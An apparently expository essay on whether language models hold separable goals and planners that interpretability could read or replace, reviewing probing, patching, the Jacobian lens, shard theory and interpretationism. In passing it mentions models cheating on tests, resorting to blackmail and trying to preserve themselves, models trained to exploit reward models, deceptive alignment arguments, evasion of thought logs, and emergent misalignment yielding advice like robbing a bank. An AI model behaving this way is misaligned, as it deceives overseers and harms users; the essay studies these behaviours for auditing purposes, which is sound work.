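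Planning seems to increase with size, but size alone doesn't determine it, since a 27-billion-parameter model used the line break and a 70-billion-parameter one didn't. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets. They think models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that most improve their predictions. This counts against a single planner that accepts any goal, at least in models of this size. They add that training on text may do little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may encourage it more.

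### A destination on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a much larger task than finding a rhyme. The model had to reach a destination on a grid with walls, drawn in text with an A for the agent and a G for the goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Before each move, it saw the whole grid and wrote some reasoning.

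It did well on small, open grids and less well on large or crowded ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success can't be explained by a habit of moving in one direction, like the one the CoinRun agent may have had.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this setting, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

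Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But in the prompt for these grids, they also explained how keys work and included the instruction that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. This text may have caused some of the model's attraction to keys.

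To see what the model represents, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the markers between the prompt and the reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square was a wall, an open square, the agent or the goal. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several squares around the real goal, but the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

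The decoded map is blurred, and the prompt already contains the exact grid, so the map adds no new information about the destination. It would be more useful if it explained the model's mistakes. To test this, the researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the real grid predicts the model's behaviour slightly better.

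Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal. They may be right, but on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move would fairly often fit a slightly wrong map by chance. When the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, more moves were correct on the decoded maps than on the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

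Another probe tried to decode the next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from those immediately after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The higher figure is hardly evidence of a hidden plan, because by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning. The probe got all of the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about a longer route, but far too little for an audit. The model may not need to store a route, because it sees the grid again before every move.

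Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's move by patching. They used pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They patched three layers, one at a time, at four places in the text, including the grid itself and the markers where the probes had worked. In 456 runs, this never changed the move.

The model's move did change when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the grid or at the last token before the move. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as giving it another grid. The model must use the destination in some form, since it usually gets there, but the experiments don't show that it uses the representation the probe reads. The information may be spread over so many layers that changing one makes no difference.

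### Steps the model doesn't write down

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had more success with the unspoken steps between a question and its answer. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, either next or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they measured how small changes to the activations h affect the activations in the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J_ℓ. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

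softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h) )

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, after "norm" rescales them. Averaging over many texts shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried this kind of swap on 50 questions that required an unspoken step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

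The direction for "ant" might already have contained the answer "6". To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the step to work out the answer. The lens can also show several steps in order. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in later and later layers.

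Some of the unspoken steps are plans. After a first line about a soldier marching into the night, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the model also changed the word before the rhyme.

In another test, the researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the latest choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. The lens showed words for the strategy that fitted the outcome, and swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice. A decision to switch is closer to an intention than "spider" is, though the prompt had named both strategies.

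The lens doesn't by itself show which information a model uses. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In another task, the model broke lines at the right length although no numbers appeared in the lens.

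A further experiment suggests that ordinary probes can mislead because most of what they detect is not what most affects the model's answer. For each unspoken step, the researchers made a probe and split its direction into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

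### How these findings do on the five tests

| | Planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Destination in GPT-OSS-20B | Unspoken step in Claude 4.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | In about half the poems | Roughly, but the prompt shows it exactly | Often, if a single word names it |
| Used | Yes | Not shown for what the probe reads | Yes, in most of the questions tested |
| Localised | In a few features at the line break | Not in any single layer tested | In one direction per word, across many layers |
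| Settable | To some other words | Only by replacing nearly everything about the grid | To other concepts of the same kind |
| Isolated | The line usually makes sense but may not rhyme | No narrow edit worked | Partly: later steps often use the new concept correctly |

The destination is the only one of the three that the researchers told the model to reach, and it has the worst results. "Rabbit" is a subgoal in finishing a couplet, and "spider" is a fact the model needs for its answer. Being able to edit a subgoal or a fact is useful, but it isn't the same as being able to give a model a new goal.

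The comparison is somewhat unfair to the grid experiment because the two studies used different models and methods. Gurnee and colleagues changed a specific concept at every position in the text and across many layers, whereas Arghal and colleagues replaced all the activations at a few positions in one layer. The agent might have been redirected by a swap that targeted only the destination but covered many layers.

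### Goals from the prompt and goals the model brings to it

The word "accountant" and the letter G are goals for a model only because of the text it is reading. Such a *prompted goal* usually disappears with the next request. A *standing goal* is one the model brings to every prompt, such as getting high ratings. Developers can learn about most prompted goals by reading the prompt, so a safety strategy that looks for a model's goal is mainly concerned with standing goals. The experiments on rhymes, grids and unspoken steps looked for prompted goals and the steps towards them.

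Goals set by the prompt are easier to study than goals a model always has, because probes, steering vectors and patching all depend on contrasts between inputs. If a model has the same goal on every prompt, patching from one prompt to another leaves the goal unchanged. Researchers then need a different contrast, such as between the model before and after it acquired the goal, or between situations in which the goal leads to different actions.

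Gurnee and colleagues compared a model that had only learned to predict text with the same model after its training as an assistant. They report that the trained assistant's internal activity includes reactions of its own. For example, when they began its reply with text that went against its preferences, the lens showed the word "BUT". This could be a sign of a standing preference, although the word shows only that something conflicts with the reply, not what the model would rather achieve.

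They also report more specific words in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one that tended to write malicious code. These words are closer to what an auditor looking for standing goals would want to find, but the researchers already knew what behavior they had trained into the models. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related, so "reward" might appear in a model whose goal is reward or in one that is only representing how it was trained.

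The useless key may be a weak example of the same thing, because the model may have learned to seek keys in training and brought that preference to the task. Researchers could test this by removing the explanation of keys from the prompt and checking whether the same internal feature leads the model to seek keys in other games. Without such tests, a standing preference is hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding of the instructions.

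Another difficulty in tracing a standing goal with an attribution graph is that the goal may influence many decisions without producing any one revealing word. Lindsey and colleagues had such a word, "rabbit", and could work backwards from it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a more general action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion. Researchers would find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, then trace what contributed to it. Hanna and Ameisen note that little earlier work has done this. To identify a standing goal, researchers would also have to trace many different actions and find the same representation behind them.

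Even this would fail if the goal had no representation of its own in the activations. In the Sokoban network, the targets' positions were easy to find, but the weights that made the network push boxes towards them were spread across many channels. Similarly, changing the position of G makes a language model go to a different square but does not change whatever makes it follow the instruction to go to G. If this tendency lies in weights throughout the network, researchers could learn to edit every prompted goal and still have no standing goal to read or replace.

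## How a model could be competent without a separable goal and planner

Three accounts describe how a model could do well at many tasks without containing a goal that anyone could find and replace. In the first, which is about computation, a model runs a huge number of short routines, none of which plans for the rest. In the second, shard theory, which is about motivation, training produces many drives, each active in certain circumstances. In the third, having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern, so the goal need not be an object inside the model. The three accounts are compatible.

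### A lookup table of short programs

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, starts from a failed expectation. Its author writes that in 2019 they would have expected systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 to be almost uncontrollable optimizers. The models didn't seem to be like that, and the post tries to explain why. LessWrong includes it on the *Agent-Structure Problem* page, which collects posts on whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure.

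In the author's picture, a language model stores *circuits*, short computations that each deal with some kind of input, rather than the answers an ordinary lookup table would hold. The circuits share neurons, so a network can hold far more of them than if each had its own. They also compose, meaning one circuit can work on another's output. But each is shallow, because one pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps.

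The *depth* of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a computer can add several pairs at once. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. GPT-3 works with lists of 12,288 numbers, so each large sum takes 14 rounds. With several such sums in each of its 96 layers, one pass has a depth of several thousand steps.

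Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this kind of estimate precise. (Shah is the researcher who debated retargeting with Wentworth.) They count the longest chain of steps between one point that people can read and the next, which in an ordinary language model means between one written token and the next. Take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies its nonlinear function, which is two steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function, which is four. The output takes three more, for a total of nine. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, the same method gives

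11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. That is 11,662 steps at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. The figure for the smallest model is 4,490. These are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps.

The limit matters for planning because, if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of a problem's size can't solve planning problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to plan much in one pass. But the theory is about problems that grow without bound, and several thousand steps may be plenty for a small one. The Sokoban network extends many pieces of path at once, and the chess network represents a move two turns ahead in a single pass. The limit also loosens as developers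 add layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that adding depth handles longer inputs more efficiently than adding width or steps of written reasoning.

### Trying one thing after another

On this account, the process that selects which circuits run is also shallow, and depends on features of a problem that a network can pick up in a few highly parallel steps. The author thinks this fits how models behave when they get stuck. They often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to construct a complicated new one. The author sees a similar pattern in cases where models have cheated on tests, resorted to blackmail or tried to preserve themselves. The models took an opportunity but did little to hide what they had done, and the act didn't seem to be part of a larger plan.

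This is an impression rather than a measurement. It dates from March 2026, and agents have since become able to work for longer. A system with a real but weak planner might also go from one poor strategy to the next. To tell such a system from one without a separable planner, experimenters could design tasks in which each failure reveals one part of the solution, then check whether the agent puts the parts together.

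An interpretability researcher examining such a model would find many small mechanisms, each important for some inputs and irrelevant to others. None would represent a goal that the others use. The model's abilities should also be patchy. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about behaviour alone: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. Its example is "chmess", chess with slightly changed rules. If the theory is right, the change should reduce a language model's performance more than a person's. The theory's weakness is that a defender can interpret "sufficiently similar" loosely enough to cover any success.

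### What the depth limit leaves out

The post argues in part that each pass hands on only one token, which carries perhaps ten bits of information. Several commenters objected that this isn't the model's whole memory. Through attention, later positions can read internal states computed at earlier ones. If layer 10 computes something at one word, layer 11 can use it at every word that follows, even though the model has written nothing about it. The planned rhyme "rabbit" may reach later words this way.

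Attention greatly widens the memory without lengthening the chain of steps. Information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can return to a lower layer only as a written token. This is why the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gains only 20 steps when its text doubles in length.

Other commenters accepted that the circuits are shallow but denied that this implies anything about agency. A logic gate is as shallow as a computation can be, yet every computer program runs on logic gates. One commenter expected circuits much shorter than a whole pass to run in series, with the output of each determining which comes next. This commenter thought a large enough structure of this kind could be very agentic. Another compared it to the brain, where makeshift mechanisms produce single thoughts that together achieve a good deal. This is the best objection to using the account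 to explain why models are not optimizers, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a researcher may find no planner among the parts.

Written reasoning raises the same difficulty. A model that writes thousands of words before acting can carry out a long chain of steps, and the author concedes that this might make the theory moot. People could then read the plan in the text, if the text reflects what the model is doing.

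The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, or fewer than a thousand per parameter. A commenter replied that this limit is far too high, because the circuits have to fit into the weights. Circuits that share neurons can also interfere with each other. In the construction that *Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses, signals from active circuits leak into circuits that should be idle and come back in the next layer as noise.

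### How a language model subtracts

The most detailed experimental support comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range.

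Three rules of this kind could be enough to single out an answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both boost 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third boosts only 158. The right answer gets the most support, even though no neuron has done the subtraction. The real model combines many more rules, and most of them are less exact.

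Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as one or more types of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The model had enough relevant heuristics for the prompts it got wrong, but they supported the right answer slightly less than they did on prompts it got right.

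The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the neat categories may partly reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also note that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes something closer to an algorithm. The three models it studies represent each number as a point on a helix, a little like a set of clock hands turning at different speeds. Some layers combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and later layers extract the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on the question into two camps, one favoring an algorithm and the other heuristics. The two findings may overlap, though, because a neuron that responds to the last digit could be responding to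 the position of one of the clock hands. Two models with the same helix may also use it differently, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in what they do with them.

Arithmetic is an imperfect test case for finding goals, because subtracting 68 from 226 requires no plan and no aim beyond answering. A model could do arithmetic by heuristics and still plan its actions in some other way. But the experiments do show that a language model can be good at a task that has a short, general algorithm without having learned that algorithm.

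### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training also splits up concepts that should be whole. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first's output.

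The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but they represent them differently. In the bred network, the symmetry of the skull appears early and lasts through the layers, and changing a single weight may open or close the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides match only at the final layer, and changing a weight produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because those pieces interfere with things that should be independent of them.

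Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence that language models are like this. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but they warn that the fracture could remain even after the mistakes stop, as it does in the skull example. They may be right, but that would mean only examining a model's internals, not observing good behaviour, could provide evidence against the hypothesis.

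Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) took such a look in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, and their results count partly against fracture. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed on it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

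So the model doesn't have a completely separate arithmetic mechanism for each format. But the repairs are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because these neurons sit near the end of the network and push directly towards an answer. Copying their activity from a run that got 158 partly amounts to copying "158". The neurons' roles were also only roughly constant across formats. On average, Naganna and colleagues could assign 30.6% of them to exactly the same heuristics in every format. The result supports a shared collection of heuristics, which falls well short of one general procedure.

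If the same held for goals, it would help interpretability researchers, because an edit made in one context would carry over to others. If goals are fractured, researchers might change an agent's aims when it writes code without changing its aims in conversation.

### Many drives and no one in charge

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), starts with how reinforcement works. Suppose a baby gets some juice and enjoys it. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the juice, such as those that made her reach for a bottle in front of her. After many such episodes, these computations reliably influence her decisions when juice is nearby but have little effect at other times. Pope and Turner call them a *shard*. Other rewards, such as company or play, produce other shards, and what she does depends on which shards her surroundings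 activate and how strong they are.

Shards can become sophisticated enough to influence planning. Once the child has a model of the world, her juice shard can favour a plan to go to the kitchen even when she can't see any juice. The theory therefore allows for planning, and even for a planner that all the shards use, but not for a single overarching goal that directs the planner.

An agent of this kind should contain several representations that each push it towards a particular outcome. Each should affect its behaviour in some contexts but not others, and removing one should leave the rest working. The maze network, which Turner helped to study, fits fairly well, since the layout of the maze affects which goal it pursues. The Craftax agent's separate sets of weights for different goals also fit fairly well, and GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to collect useless keys may too.

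The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models is harder for shard theory to explain, because it did more than repeat the habits that its training had rewarded. A defender could say that the model had acquired one broad shard for pleasing reward models, but if shards can be that broad, the theory rules out little. An agent with a single dominant shard active in every context has a goal. To be testable, the theory has to predict which drives a given course of training will produce and when they will be active.

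Another objection is that a collection of drives may not last. Someone with one drive to save money and another to spend it wastes effort undoing her own work, and if she can reflect on this, she has a reason to adopt a consistent policy. Capable agents might do the same, and training would reinforce this whenever the conflict lowered their reward. But an agent can settle frequent conflicts without a single overall goal, as people often do with rules of thumb such as saving a tenth of their income.

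### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented that idea, and the tendency came from many parts that dealt with other things.

Dennett called this way of predicting a system the *intentional stance*. One assumes that the system has certain beliefs and desires, then works out what it would rationally do given them. In his view, if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have those beliefs and desires, whatever its internal structure. Philosophers call positions of this kind *interpretationism*. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

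In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use a similar idea against a well-known argument about deception. According to that argument, training will probably produce a model that fakes good behaviour, because far more possible goals would lead a model to fake it during training than would make it sincere. Belrose and Pope reply that this treats a goal as an inner object selected from a large stock during training, separately from the behaviour it shapes. They call this assumption *goal realism* and reject it. They also argue that a "goal slot", a place in the network that could hold any goal, would be inefficient, and that a system trained for particular purposes does not need one.

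If they are right, a researcher who took a network apart would find causes of its behaviour, but should not expect one of them to be "the goal". The absence of such a part wouldn't show that the model has no goals, just as the chess program's style of play was real without being written down anywhere. Some aims clearly are inner objects, though, such as the planned word "rabbit" that Lindsey and colleagues found and replaced in Claude. Such findings are compatible with interpretationism, under which a model can have a goal without them. Finding a lasting goal in a similar form would therefore weaken Belrose and Pope's argument more than Dennett's.

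Researchers have turned the intentional stance into a measurement. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, a simplified version of their measure is

the largest average value of log₂ p(a) + log₂ n

where a is the action the system takes and p(a) is the probability of that action for an agent pursuing the goal. The average is over the system's actual choices. The agent may be more or less determined, and the measure uses whichever degree of determination predicts best. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and the goal is cheese. If it always turns towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores about 0.28, and at 50% it scores nothing.

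In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. They tested each model on subtasks, used the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Unlike a plain success rate, this method distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully use its abilities.

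### What behaviour can't settle

Like any other behavioural test, these measures can't distinguish between systems that produce the same behaviour in different ways. A car that follows a table of turns to the railway station scores as high as one with a route planner. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recalls the classic version of this problem, Ned Block's "Blockhead", which is an imaginary giant lookup table that passes for intelligent. The paper adds that findings from inside language models challenge the view that they work so simply. An interpretationist can accept that the car with the table has the goal of reaching the station, but someone who wants to send the car to the hospital instead still needs to know whether it uses a table or a planner.

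Predictions about new situations are also less reliable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot and colleagues, derives bounds on what an observer can infer about an agent's actions in an unfamiliar environment, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Agents with different world models can behave the same way so far and still diverge later, and more data of the same kind won't always distinguish them. Similarly, an observer who sees only behaviour can't distinguish the two cleaning robots until they meet a potted plant.

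Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They examine behavioural measures and attempts to find goals in internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer does have to choose which goals to consider. The mouse that always turns towards the cheese looks highly goal-directed if "reach the cheese" is one of those goals, but may look aimless if the only one is "reach the water". But once observers have fixed a list of goals and a set of situations, they can agree on the score. The choice of goals matters most when nobody knows which ones to list, as is usually the case for an auditor.

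### Work that lasts for hours

Models now complete tasks so long that their success is hard to explain with any of the three accounts. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

An agent can't reliably complete such tasks by reflexively getting every step right. If each of its 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being right, it will get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that often succeeds must be noticing its mistakes and recovering from them, so something has to detect that the work so far isn't what the task requires.

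On the shallow-circuits account, much of this can happen outside the network. The instructions stay in the context, the agent writes notes, and a failed test prints an error message that sets off the next circuit, so a long task is many short ones joined by text. A shard theorist has to explain why an agent isn't constantly distracted, and could answer that the prompt, present at every step, keeps the same drive active. For an interpretationist, hours of successful work towards one result are about as good a reason as there could be to attribute a goal, though they don't show whether the agent aims to finish the task or only to pass the tests. Success on long tasks is therefore strong evidence against simple reflexes, but it doesn't favour any one of the three accounts, or a hidden planner, over the others.

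Failures may be more informative. Hägele and colleagues examined them in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), asking whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of the average result, and *variance* is how much the results differ from one another:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

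Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has an incoherence of 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1, although each of its answers is also off by 10.

Hägele and colleagues found that, on all the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less coherent in others. They conclude that future systems' failures on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

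Small errors that build up would produce this pattern, because they have more time to accumulate in a longer task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A model of errors in transformers* that on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, slight inaccuracies in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token.

The finding fits shallow circuits and shards better than it fits a single stable, unintended goal. But it is weak evidence that there is no planner. A planner working from a noisy picture of the world would also fail in a different way each time. A burglar who tries a window one night and the back door the next has the same aim both nights, but a measure based only on whether he got in could record his failures as incoherent. Incoherence is also variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while the error falls. If squared bias falls from 75 to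 10 and variance falls from 25 to 10, the total error drops from 100 to 20, but incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. Finally, the study tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which came out in 2025 and can't work alone for nearly as long as the best models of 2026.

### Will more capable models have a planner?

The obvious reply to all three accounts is that it is too early to tell. The post on shallow circuits attributes this reply to a critic, who argues that current models are capable but nowhere near as superhuman as the systems people originally worried about, and that strong optimization may appear by the end of 2026 or in the five years after.

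There are reasons to expect a model to have a separable goal and planner. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favor this structure, and Flint points out that separate parts can save computation. Developers also increasingly train models by reinforcement on long tasks, where a bad plan lowers the reward more than a clumsy sentence does.

Other considerations suggest that training may not produce a separable planner. One commenter suggested that gradient descent, which adjusts weights to do better on each training example, favours local tricks, whereas evolution selects for whatever helps over a whole lifetime and so can favour something as general as the human ability to learn. Another critic claims that larger language models make decisions in a more complicated and more widely distributed way, contrary to early theorists' expectation that decision-making would become simpler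 and easier to separate as systems improved. Neither offers experiments in support. A planner in the weights is also less necessary if a model can plan in writing.

This last point depends on how developers build models. In an ordinary transformer, the hidden chain of steps grows with the number of layers, and hardly at all with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a network instead passes its internal state from each token to the next, as recurrent networks do, the chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text. It can grow further if the model reasons in vectors that nobody can read instead of words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* recommends tracking a closely related measure for new AI systems. A model with such a design could run a long search without writing any of it down, and the depth limits of present models would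 not be a reason to doubt that it did.

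## What interpretability can aim at when there is no separable goal

If a model's aims are scattered across many drives, or exist only as a pattern in its behaviour, researchers can't read its goal from one part of the network. They can still read other things that matter for safety, such as what the model represents as true, what character it is playing, and whether it has detected that it is being tested. Developers would learn less from any of these than from a goal, because knowing a goal could help them predict what the model will do in untested situations.

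### Beliefs and other attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers interpret AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "the window is open". The attitudes include believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, intending to make it true, and assigning it a probability. Identifying concepts isn't enough, because a researcher who finds "kill" and "humans" active in a model can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, because a model that represents a war may believe that one has started or may have the goal of starting one.

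Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means building a system that uses the details of a model's computation to list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, a very simple log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

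This approach doesn't require a separable goal. Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having goals in a broad sense, and he thinks a network can have attitudes without being built around them. Dennett would agree, but Chalmers lets the interpreter use the network's internals as well as its behaviour. It is difficult to decide which internal states count as which attitudes. Philosophical theories mostly rely on *information* (a state represents cats if it is active when there are cats) or on *use* (a state represents cats if it makes the system act in ways directed at cats). Probes test for information and interventions test for use. According to Chalmers, few people think either principle gives a complete theory.

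Most of the results so far concern beliefs about very simple worlds. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the representation of a black piece to that of a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Another group combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. This let them read "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for that sentence, but they could read only the kinds of fact they had prepared for. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody expected, but they mostly list them without showing how they fit together.

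Goals are harder to log than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for "there is a black piece on e4" because they can look at the board, but they have no independent record of what an ordinary model wants. A log of beliefs alone could still reveal when a model tells a user one thing while representing another. But it would not show what the model will do, since a burglar and a night watchman may have the same beliefs about where the safe is and act differently. Chalmers says that propositional interpretability "doesn't remotely guarantee AI safety", because a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the log.

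### Traits and characters

A character trait affects behaviour in many situations, so reading one could tell developers more than reading a single belief. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a phenomenon called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

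Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it became malicious, and subtracted the most effective ones from the retrained models to see whether they improved.

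Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful is active in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation because imitating them made the model more likely to give that advice.

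The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the models scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test began to show misalignment when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code. This is good evidence that reading a trait from a model's internals can reveal what sampling its answers misses.

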